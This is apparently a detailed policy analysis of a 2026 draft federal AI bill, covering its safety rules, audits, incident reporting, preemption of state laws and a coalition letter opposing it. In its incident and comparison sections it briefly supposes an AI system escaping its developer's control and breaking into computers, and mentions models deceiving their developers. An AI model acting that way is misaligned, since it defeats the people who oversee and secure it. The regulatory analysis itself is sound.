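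### Which models and risks the rules cover

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as the state laws do, by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. The draft also keeps the states' $500 million threshold for large frontier developers, but a smaller company counts as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

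The computing threshold already looks out of date. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would not have to publish risk reports when they released models below the threshold, or tell the government about incidents involving those models, however capable they were. The state laws have the same weakness.

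*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, suggests that officials could fix problems like this because the Commerce Secretary could update "key statutory definitions" by rule. The power in the bill text is narrower. The Secretary could specify when a change to a model is large enough to require a new report, but it is not clear that the Secretary could change the definition of a frontier model. For that definition, the bill only requires CAISI to send Congress yearly recommendations, starting in January 2028.

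The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also closely follows the one in the state laws. It sets the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covers the same three routes to that harm: help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from human control. The draft excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Future of Privacy Forum points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft does not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. A model that helped criminals carry out many small attacks could therefore meet the definition.

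### The agency and its budget

Section 102 would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI, known under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, is an office in the Commerce Department that tests models from companies that volunteer them. It would keep testing American and foreign systems and writing voluntary standards, and would also license auditors, receive their findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general.

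The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, compared with its current $15 million. Trahan called this a "tenfold" increase in an interview with Hendrix in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), though it is a little less than sevenfold. As she acknowledged, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could charge fees to auditors and large developers, and could pay technical experts more than usual federal salaries.

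One clause in this section forbids any government to regulate a company's activity using information the company shares with CAISI under the section. This would encourage companies to volunteer their models for testing. But the section also gives CAISI its role in enforcing the audit rules, and a company could try to use the clause to keep damaging information out of an enforcement case.

### Plans, reports and incidents

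Under section 111, a large frontier developer has a year from enactment to publish a frontier AI framework and must then follow it. The framework covers mostly the same topics as those required by the state laws, including how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any significant change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it.

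Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments, and outsiders' role in those assessments. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions. They may not knowingly mislead the public about catastrophic risk in these reports.

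Developers must report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovery. These include unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, the last category could include every time a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring a safeguard, so the Commerce Department would probably have to narrow it. The draft also sets up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but does not require them to use it.

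Suppose the draft is in force and a developer that earned $600 million last year discovers on 1 March that thieves have copied its frontier model's weights. The developer counts as a large frontier developer, and the theft is a critical safety incident even if nobody has used the stolen model. The developer has until 16 March to send CAISI a confidential report. The report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a frontier model.

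If the theft creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, by 2 March. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* incorrectly says this report goes to CAISI. The draft also applies the 15-day rule "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, which is presumably a drafting mistake. A company could argue that telling the police replaces its report to CAISI, which would leave the expert agency uninformed about the most dangerous incidents.

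Suppose the developer sends its report to CAISI on 15 April, 30 days late. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the developer could owe up to $30 million, or 5% of its yearly revenue, for the late report alone. If it had also ignored the security measures in its own framework, it would have broken a second rule and could owe up to another $1 million for each day of that violation.

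### The role of state attorneys general

The federal attorney general can sue for these penalties or for a court order making the company comply. State attorneys general who opt in can do the same and also receive the confidential incident and audit reports. Trahan's office argues this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

It does so only in part. Once the federal attorney general sues a company, no state can sue over the same violations while the federal case continues. If a state has already sued, its case stops until the federal one ends, and resumes only if the court dismisses the federal case without deciding the merits. States could act when the federal government did nothing, but an administration that wanted to protect a company could sue it first, keep the states waiting and perhaps settle cheaply.

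### Licensed auditors

Section 112 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization within a year of enactment and to undergo an audit every six months. CAISI licenses these private auditors. To get a license, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods. CAISI must revoke the license if the auditor loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected.

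The auditor sees unredacted records and can question staff. It checks whether the company obeys the law and its own framework, and whether the framework is good enough. Under the draft, the framework's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This principle is sensible but would be very hard to apply. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use the test to justify a great deal of risk.

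CAISI can order extra audits, for instance if someone steals a model's weights. An auditor who learns something that undermines an earlier favorable finding must report it within seven days, and the company then has seven days to respond. But neither the auditor nor CAISI can stop a release. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, that the draft does not require companies to get a license or government approval before releasing a model.

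Bullock's main criticism of the audit section is that it may not make companies act on the auditors' findings. The draft penalizes a company that fails to hire an auditor, withholds records or files a misleading report, but does not clearly penalize one that ignores the auditor's recommendations. CAISI might be able to fill the gap with a regulation, but Bullock doubts that courts would accept it, because they have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

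The draft also shields auditors from most lawsuits. If a model they have audited causes a catastrophe, victims can sue them only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity does not extend to AI developers. It might persuade firms to take on risky auditing work, but a careless auditor would have little to fear except losing its license, so much would depend on how strictly CAISI supervised auditors.

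### Whistleblowers

Section 113 bars employers from punishing employees or contractors for reporting violations of federal AI law to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. A worker who wins gets the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employers cannot use an arbitration agreement to avoid these rules.

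Section 113 would not protect an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment. Bullock calls this omission "a serious defect", since companies could create severe risks without breaking any law. Senator Chuck Grassley's separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. California and other states already protect employees who report lawbreaking, so Bullock thinks section 113 adds little. According to Bullock, Trahan's office told critics it might fix both this problem and the weak enforcement of audits.

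The whistleblower protection has no expiry date, unlike the rules on transparency and audits. But it covers only violations of federal law, and far fewer federal AI rules would remain after sections 111 and 112 expire.

### How the federal rules compare with the state laws

Much of section 111 comes almost word for word from California's SB 53. The main differences, most of which Future of Privacy Forum identifies, are these:

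| | The draft | The state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue for the basic duties | $50 million | None |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Harm needed before an incident counts | No | In most cases |
| Outside audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Every year in Illinois, without licensing |
| Public access to audit results | CAISI's summaries of combined findings | In Illinois, a summary and redacted copy of each report |
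| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |

The draft is stronger than the state laws on incidents. Under those laws, the developer in the example would probably have nothing to report unless the theft led to injury or other serious harm. The draft would also cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control and broke into other computers without hurting anyone, if the system was above the computing threshold. SB 53 missed such incidents in 2026. But the draft leaves out a category in the state laws for models that deceive their developers, and its 15-day deadline is much longer than New York's and Illinois's. California and Illinois also do more for whistleblowers, by requiring frontier developers to tell employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

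Experts disagree about whether the draft's penalties are harsher than those in state laws. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the draft would "vastly expand" companies' potential liability because it multiplies the fine by the number of days. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may be more lenient, because it reads the daily rule as a cap of $1 million a day, and the state laws don't clearly contain such a cap. Zweifel-Keegan's argument is stronger for long delays. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million under the draft, while a state would have to persuade a court that one late report was many violations. The draft also doesn't clearly cap the total fine for different violations on the same day.

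Bullock argues that the biggest difference from state law is rulemaking. The Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for frameworks and model reports, which California cannot do under SB 53. Bullock writes that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards cursorily, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department could.

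Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices but gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. Since companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Under the draft, companies would still hire their own auditors, but CAISI would write conflict-of-interest rules, set minimum requirements for audits and revoke the licenses of auditors who failed to meet them.

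This advantage depends on officials using their powers, and Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety. The department would also have to work fast, because the first frameworks and audits might not arrive until a year after enactment, and the rules would expire two years later. Bullock still thinks it is worth giving the federal government experience in regulating AI before a crisis. He considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but judges it "net-negative" as written because it preempts too many state laws.

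### Three years without state rules on development

In return for these federal rules, states would lose the power to pass or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," Trahan told Hendrix, adding that preemption without a meaningful standard would be a moratorium. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed. The ban and the federal rules would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Trahan wants that deadline to force lawmakers to reconsider the law. The ban would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up its channel for incident reports. California might therefore have to stop enforcing SB 53 months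 before the federal rules fully replaced it.

### Workers, research and cybersecurity

The rest of the draft is less contentious. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The Labor Department would open a research hub on AI and work, publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and study ways to help displaced workers. Other sections would fund AI education, establish a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, and extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Large frontier developers would have to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. According to DLA Piper, several of these provisions come from earlier bipartisan bills, including one by Lieu on prize competitions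 for AI research.

The sponsors left out copyright, a priority for the White House, and discrimination by AI systems, a subject that Zweifel-Keegan says Republicans had come to regard as unacceptable in an AI bill. They also left out rules to protect children because the Energy and Commerce Committee was already considering a separate package of them.

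## Who signed the letter of 18 June 2026 and what it argues

Demand Progress and its allies sent their letter two weeks after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft for feedback. They addressed it to Senate party leaders John Thune and Charles Schumer, House party leaders Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, and the senior members of "the Committees of jurisdiction". They could not name the committees because no committee had the bill yet. The signers asked Congress to reject the draft and proposed no changes to its text.

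### The signers

The list of signers has 138 entries, which fits Demand Progress's count of "130+" groups. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and AFSCME, a union of public employees, are each listed twice, once as a national union and once through a local branch. Thirteen entries are bare web addresses, and one is an individual, the Vermont state representative Monique Priestley.

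Three more entries read "Minnesota House of Representatives", "Minnesota State Senate" and "Venice". These are probably the affiliations of people who filled in a sign-up form, so they are not evidence that either Minnesota chamber took a position. The November 2025 letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), has similar entries for Cornell University, the University of Essex and New York City Public Schools. The University of Essex, which is British, is very unlikely to have taken an official position on a US defense bill.

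About 25 entries come from groups that work on child safety, screen time or sex trafficking, including Common Sense Media and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. No other field has more entries. The American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild of America West signed, as did the three unions above. Around 15 arts groups signed, including the Songwriters Guild of America and Baltimore Clayworks, along with consumer groups such as Public Citizen and the National Consumer Law Center. Environmental groups such as the Center for Biological Diversity and Oil Change International also signed, although the letter does not mention energy, water or data centers.

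The signers include AI policy groups such as the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. But few signers work mainly on catastrophic risk, the subject of the draft's safety rules. The Alliance for Secure AI is one exception.

The June letter's signatory list has 138 entries, down from 255 on the November 2025 letter. About 85 appear on both, so about 50 are new and some 170 of the earlier names are missing.

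| | May 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIU, American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| CWA (national union) | No | Signed | Signed |
| AFSCME, Writers Guild of America West, Oxfam America | No | No | Signed |
| Mozilla, EPIC, Center for Democracy & Technology, Encode AI | Signed | Signed | No |
| SAG-AFTRA | No | Signed | No |
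| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | No | No |

A group's absence from the letter does not show that it had come to support preemption. Encode AI, for example, had signed the Tech Oversight Project's letter against Trahan's deal only four weeks earlier. Lack of time does not obviously explain the shorter list, since the June groups had two weeks, while the November groups wrote two days after Steve Scalise revealed the defense bill plan. Some groups may have found a draft with federal safety rules harder to condemn than a plain ban on state laws, but this is a guess.

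### What the signers concede

The signers write that they are "not against a national approach to AI", and they like parts of the draft. They call "worthwhile" both its support for federal standards, workforce training and AI literacy and its transparency rules for the largest developers. They also describe two of its stronger features, CAISI's power to write audit rules and enforcement by state attorneys general, as "legitimate proposals".

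Demand Progress had taken a harder line in July 2025, when it organized a letter to President Trump also titled *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. Its signers told him there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". The June 2026 signers said Congress could override state laws only if it first offered "far stronger protections" in every area affected. The two positions are compatible, because a moratorium suspends state laws without replacing them, but the 2026 condition gives the bill's sponsors something to negotiate over.

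The signers reject supporters' claim that the ban has become narrower, writing that "it is not". On the wording alone, they are wrong. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered almost any regulation of AI models and systems, while the draft's ban would last three years and cover only laws "specifically regulating the development" of models. The signers' view depends on their argument that developers can control a deployed model's behavior only by changing how they train it. They also describe the defense bill proposal of late 2025 as "near-identical", although House leaders never published its text.

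### Passing the good provisions alone

The signers first argue that Congress can pass the worthwhile provisions "on their own merits, whenever it likes", and so should not have to accept preemption in exchange for them. This is hard to reconcile with the November letter, in which many of the same groups complained about "Congress's inability to enact comprehensive legislation".

Congress can pass narrow AI laws. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since May 2026 has required online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Several of the draft's sections on research and the workforce come from earlier bipartisan bills and might well pass separately.

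Obernolte accepted mandatory rules, such as audits and incident reports, as part of a deal that included preemption. Without preemption, he and other Republicans would have much less reason to vote for them. Bullock adds that state AI laws have proved far easier to pass than federal ones. The signers are right that Congress could require audits without stopping states from regulating, but it may not have the votes to pass audits alone.

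Bullock suggests another possible deal, "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would override only state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and replace them with federal rules on the same subjects. If the draft clearly did no more than that, Bullock expects most AI safety advocates and some other opponents, such as child safety groups, would support it or stay neutral. The signers do not discuss this option.

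### Whether a patchwork exists

The sponsors wrote in their op-ed that companies would otherwise have to navigate "dozens of different legal regimes". The signers reply that this patchwork "has not materialized", because states have passed very few laws that regulate AI companies and have deliberately harmonized them.

The signers cite no count of state AI laws, though one was available. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 put specific duties on AI developers or on businesses that deploy AI, and only 12 states had passed such laws. Many of the rest were budget items, such as money for university AI programs. Hayden is not against preemption in principle, which makes the finding more persuasive. But the count leaves out laws on self-driving cars, which the signers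 include among the AI laws they say the draft endangers.

The claim about harmonization is strongest for the three frontier safety laws. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set" with shared definitions and core duties. A think tank report, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, six of them state bills, and finds the same four basic measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills before passing them, while Illinois kept its audits. But a company that follows the strictest of the three laws will meet most of the requirements of the other two.

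OpenAI seems comfortable with this. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

Engine, which lobbies for startups, gives the best evidence against the signers. It reports that legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in the 2026 sessions and that at least a dozen became law. Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm. Georgia's law extends to chatbots built into other platforms. Tennessee has made it a felony, in Engine's summary, to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and lets people sue for $150,000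 in damages. Engine has an interest in making that law sound broad, but nobody harmonized these laws, and a company could not easily satisfy Tennessee's by carefully following Washington's.

The signers are therefore right about frontier models but wrong about chatbots. Their error on chatbots gives the sponsors only limited support, because most chatbot laws regulate products already on the market, and the draft is meant to leave those laws alone. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects the draft to "leave much of the current state patchwork intact". The draft would change little for chatbots, where state laws differ most, and would have its largest effect on frontier models, where the main state laws are already similar.

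### The cost of lawsuits

The signers say the ban's greatest danger is "the threat of the lawsuit itself". They argue that AI companies would claim that almost any state AI law, including those on civil rights, child safety and consumer fraud, regulates development. A state attorney general with a limited budget, facing years in court against some of the world's richest companies, might then never bring a case. Preemption could therefore block enforcement even if the companies' claims would fail in court.

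The signers give one example of companies already preparing this argument. When California considered AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from certain risky chatbots, critics said it would force companies to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". The footnote cites a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, not anything an AI company wrote or filed in court. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025, so no judge considered the point.

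xAI's two lawsuits against state AI laws are more informative. California fought back and has kept its training data law in force so far. Colorado's legislature replaced its ban on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker law within weeks of a court order pausing enforcement. The lawsuit was not the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the original law in 2024. It still shows that a company can help bring down a state AI law without a final judgment.

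Neither lawsuit relied on a federal preemption statute. The draft would give companies an extra argument, but Section 121 of the text by Obernolte and Trahan also provides ways to answer it. The section preserves state laws of general applicability, remedies under state common law, and laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. The signers' warning about ordinary fraud and civil rights cases is weak, because an attorney general bringing one could cite the exception for laws of general applicability and hope for a quick ruling.

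Their argument is stronger for laws written specifically for AI, such as those on chatbots and children. Bullock notes that the phrase "specifically regulating" does not appear in any preemption statute, so judges would have no direct precedent to follow. The first few cases could take years, and other states might wait for the results before enforcing their own laws.

The signers give no figures on what such cases cost or how often attorneys general drop them. Attorneys general also work together, as they did when 40 of them opposed the 2025 moratorium and 36 opposed the defense bill plan, according to the law firm Kelley Drye, though signing a letter costs much less than fighting a lawsuit. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying more clearly which state laws the ban covers, and Bullock has asked the sponsors for a clarifying amendment.

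### Audits without clear consequences

The signers are close to correct when they write that the draft, even with its audits, would not force any company "to actually make its product safe" or to withhold a dangerous one.

If an auditor concludes, for example, that a large developer's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate, section 112 gives the developer 30 days to send CAISI a report. The report must include the auditor's concerns and recommendations, the developer's response, and the auditor's opinion on whether that response is good enough. Within another 14 days, the developer must tell the auditor what corrective actions it has taken, "if any". A developer that honestly reports that it has taken no corrective action still complies with these requirements. The section sets no penalty for failing the audit, a gap that Bullock criticized.

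CAISI would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Since only auditors hold licenses, that phrase may apply mainly to them. Even if CAISI ordered developers to fix problems, disobeying would not be on the section's list of punishable violations.

The best reply to the signers is section 111, which requires a large developer to implement and "comply with" its own published safety framework. If a framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk and the company releases one anyway, the government can seek daily fines and a court order. So the draft could keep a dangerous model off the market, but only if the company had promised not to release it, and a company could avoid this by promising little. The Commerce Department might prevent that with regulations that set a minimum quality for frameworks and thresholds for managing catastrophic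 risk, but the draft does not require it to set either.

Trahan's office lists the draft's safety requirements in its FAQ as "Transparency, auditing, and whistleblower anti-retaliation requirements", none of which is a standard that a model has to meet. The draft puts audits on a six-month schedule and does not stop a company from releasing a model between them, so it does not support the GW Regulatory Studies Center's description of a "comprehensive product safety compliance regime" in which an outside assessor checks an AI system before it reaches the market. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, is closer to the text in describing a "procedural approach" under which companies must show that they have identified and managed risks.

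The signers' criticism applies equally to the state laws they defend. California, New York and Illinois do not set a level of safety for models either, and only Illinois requires audits. The weakness of the federal rules is therefore a reason to let states pass stronger laws, which the signers also want, but a poor reason to prefer the existing ones. Bullock expects that states would otherwise pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny, and thinks losing those would be worse than losing any current law.

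### The evidence of harm

The signers list harms that AI has already caused to children, women, workers and patients, and cite evidence in footnotes. The evidence varies widely in quality and age.

The letter is strongest on children, where its examples are recent and involve widely used products. The signers cite an August 2025 CNBC report on Meta's internal rules for chatbots and a January 2026 CNN report on lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, which Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle. The letter's phrase "pushed minors toward suicide" states an allegation as fact, because a settlement is not a court finding that a chatbot caused a death.

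The signers cite academic research and a 2023 analysis by Home Security Heroes for their claim that people have used AI to make sexual deepfakes of "thousands of women and girls". According to the footnote, 96% of deepfake models and about 99% of deepfake pornography videos target women, and roughly 15% of US high school students know of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school. The first two figures don't show how many people have been targeted, but the third suggests that "thousands" could be too low.

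The signers write that AI is "already producing biased outcomes in hiring and in medical care", citing a 2018 Reuters story about a recruiting tool that Amazon had scrapped and a 2019 study in *Science*. Both sources predate ChatGPT by at least three years. They show that automated systems can discriminate, but provide little evidence about AI in 2026.

The signers cite AI companies' safety frameworks to support their claims about cyberattacks and weapons. These frameworks describe how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, so they are poor evidence that anyone has used a model in an attack. The footnote also refers to the wrong earlier note, the one with the Cato blog post. The signers could have used a much better example, Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find security flaws had prompted Trahan to work on the draft.

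Finally, the signers write that attorneys general from all 50 states have warned Congress about AI and children. They cite a 2023 letter that asked Congress to study the problem. The 2025 letters from attorneys general had fewer signatures but addressed preemption directly, so they would have supported the signers' case better.

Together the footnotes show that AI has hurt people, which the sponsors do not deny. They are weaker evidence that the draft would leave those people unprotected. Trahan's office responds that states would keep their laws on civil rights, workplace protection, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material, and that victims could still sue under product liability law. Most of the harms the signers list fall into one of these areas, at least when a general law covers them.

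### A floor or a ceiling

The signers write near the end of the letter, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." The Consumer Federation of America quoted only this passage when it announced that it had signed.

The sponsors' best reply is that a floor would not give companies the single standard they want. If Congress required a safety report, Illinois added an audit and New York added a shorter deadline, companies would have to follow three sets of rules. That burden is real, but it would probably be modest for firms with more than $500 million in revenue, because the current frontier laws are similar. The sponsors have a stronger case for smaller firms, because some state rules on development, such as California's training data law, apply to companies of any size.

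The signers' test is whether Congress offers "far stronger protections" in each area where it overrides state law. On frontier safety, the draft comes fairly close because of its audits and rulemaking powers, but it falls short because it has a slower deadline for incident reports and weaker whistleblower protections.

Trahan's office explains that the draft would override California's training data law and require reports only from frontier developers, exempting startups and open-source developers. The draft's list of topics for those reports does not mention training data. The draft would also override part of California's law on marking AI content and replace the mandatory marks with voluntary federal standards. The signers describe this as an "admission" that the ban "wipes out" both laws, but they omit the word "partial," which Trahan's office put beside the second.

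Congress could also mix the two approaches. Hayden points to Senator Blackburn's draft, which would set national rules but let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. The sponsors would presumably answer that their draft does something similar by leaving the regulation of deployment to the states. The signers reply that a company cannot change how a deployed model behaves without changing how it develops the model.

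### The press release

Demand Progress described the draft less carefully to the public than to Congress. In its press release, it wrote that the bill "would impose a federal ban preventing states from regulating AI", without mentioning that the ban covers only the development of models. The signers also use the phrase "a federal ban on state regulation of AI" in the letter, but they then explain the sponsors' distinction between development and deployment and argue against it.

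The press release also leaves out everything the signers conceded. According to its subtitle, the bill "Would Kill State AI Enforcement", but the letter lists enforcement by state attorneys general among the draft's "legitimate proposals". Colin McGlynn, an AI policy adviser at the Demand Progress Education Fund, said in the release that state laws are "the only legal safeguards we have" against AI that harms children, creates deepfakes, and makes life-or-death decisions about health, jobs and the military. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a federal safeguard against some deepfakes, and states have no power over how the US military uses AI.

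Six days before the letter, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. This was a far more forceful intervention against an AI company than any state had made. Bullock doubts the order's legal basis and sees the order as a reason for Congress to pass a proper law. The order is a counterexample to the signers' statement that states are "the only enforcers in the country doing anything" about harm from AI.

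The release's mistake of calling the bill "introduced" is more forgivable. The draft's first page uses the standard House bill template, which reads "Mr. OBERNOLTE (for himself, Mrs. TRAHAN) introduced the following bill", with blanks for the number and the committee. Journalists used the word too, as in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which calls the text both "introduced" and a "discussion draft". The signers correctly call it a discussion draft in the letter.

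## Which state laws a ban on regulating AI development would reach

The signers of the June letter think the draft would endanger almost every state AI law, while the sponsors think it would override only a few. Both groups are interpreting section 121, which takes up less than three of the draft's 269 pages. The June text, which changed in July, would have barred states, cities and counties from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

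### The text of the ban

The ban's reach depends on definitions, some of which Obernolte and Trahan wrote only for the section of the draft that contains the ban. They define an AI model as a set of numbers, learned from training data, that turns an input into a prediction. The definition has no size threshold, so it covers the largest chatbot models as well as a small model that a software firm has trained to score job applications. The ban on state rules would therefore apply to every developer's models, even though the draft's safety rules would apply only to frontier developers.

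A developer is anyone who sets the goals of a model's training and trains or substantially modifies the model before deployment. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, training it further for its own purposes, becomes the developer of the new version. Development means everything a developer does with a model before deployment, including testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

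States would keep their general laws and common law remedies, such as lawsuits over negligence or defective products. They would also keep their powers under the draft and their laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, including laws on offering or using products that contain the model.

The ban has an exception for "generally applicable" laws, but according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, experts agree on very little about the phrase beyond the basic idea that such a law does not single out AI.

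The exception for deployment has a different problem: it saves too much if judges read it literally. The reports that California's SB 53 requires on new models and serious incidents are due upon or after deployment, so a literal reading would save much of a law that the sponsors plainly mean to replace. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by finding that the federal rules on the same subject implicitly preempt those parts of SB 53. But once judges depart from the literal wording, it is hard to predict what else the exception saves.

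The line between development and deployment is also unclear at release. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release counts as development and releasing it as deployment, so a state law that bars companies from releasing models that fail a safety test regulates both. Companies also keep retraining their models after release, and each new version seems to have its own development period.

It is also unclear who must have access to a model before it counts as deployed. Under the federal safety rules, deploying a frontier model means giving a third party access to it, except for development or assessment. Section 121's definition doesn't require third-party access or include that exception. A state could argue that a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff start using it, or when outside testers receive it. The company would answer that development lasts until customers get the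 model.

A preempted law normally stays on the state's books, so California could presumably resume enforcing SB 53 when the three-year ban expired. It is less clear what would happen to a law passed during the ban, because the draft forbids states even to "establish" such a law.

### What the sponsors expect

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier safety laws, preempt state laws on model development, such as California's AB 2013 (training data) and part of SB 942 (marks on AI content), and preserve general laws and laws on deployment.

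States would lose the power to enforce their own frontier laws whether those laws were "preempted" or, in the gentler term, "federalized". If the laws were federalized, states could enforce a federal version.

Surprisingly, the office says the ban would reach part of SB 942. The law's hidden marks go into content that a system generates while people are using it, and no system can reach the law's threshold of a million monthly users before its release. The office does not explain which part the ban would reach or why. The reason may be that a developer can build the marking into a model through training. But if that makes SB 942 a law on development, many rules about how chatbots behave are laws on development too.

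The sponsors' example therefore supports the signers' broad reading of the ban. But a court would give much less weight to a fact sheet from Trahan's office than to the bill text, and under that text California has good grounds for keeping most or all of SB 942.

### Whether a rule on behavior is a rule on training

In the letter organized by Demand Progress, the signers argue that a company can stop a model from doing something dangerous only by training it not to. If a state forbids AI to help people build biological weapons, generate child sexual abuse material or deny loans based on race, the company has to change how it develops the model to obey. The signers add that AI companies' own safety frameworks treat training as the main safety measure and content filters as a weak last defense.

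Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* applies the same argument to several fields. An employer, for instance, cannot repair a biased hiring model because only the developer can retrain it. The group adds that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so training records may be the only way to find out what went wrong or to prove that an algorithm treated people differently by race or sex.

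Besides training, companies also filter a model's inputs and outputs, give it standing instructions, and restrict who can use it, so the claim that training is the only remedy is too strong. These measures are often less reliable than good training, but most laws do not require perfection. Two of the letter's three examples are also poor, because states already prohibit race discrimination in lending and the production of child sexual abuse material under general laws, which the draft preserves.

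States could also influence training without regulating it. A law could forbid employers from using hiring software that produces discriminatory results, and vendors would then have to fix their models or lose customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers only a broader law that would keep employers from using AI at all, which it rightly thinks states are unlikely to pass.

The argument about evidence is better. People who sue a company can normally demand its relevant documents, and the draft would not affect that because the right comes from general rules of court procedure. But states could no longer require developers to create or publish training records before anyone sued. A rejected job applicant who never learns that a model was biased has no reason to sue, and even if the applicant did, the company might not have kept the records.

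If a law never mentions training but a company could comply only by retraining its model, a judge would still have to decide whether the law "specifically" regulates development.

### Bullock's legal analysis

"Specifically regulating" has no direct precedent, so Bullock compares it with phrases that courts have interpreted. Some federal statutes preempt every state law "relating to" a subject, which courts read to include any law with a connection or reference to it. "Specifically regulating" is clearly narrower. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, preempts only state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject. A judge applying that phrase looks at whether the state law's wording names what the federal law protects. Bullock thinks "specifically" is broader than "expressly", and that judges might also consider what a law makes companies do in practice.

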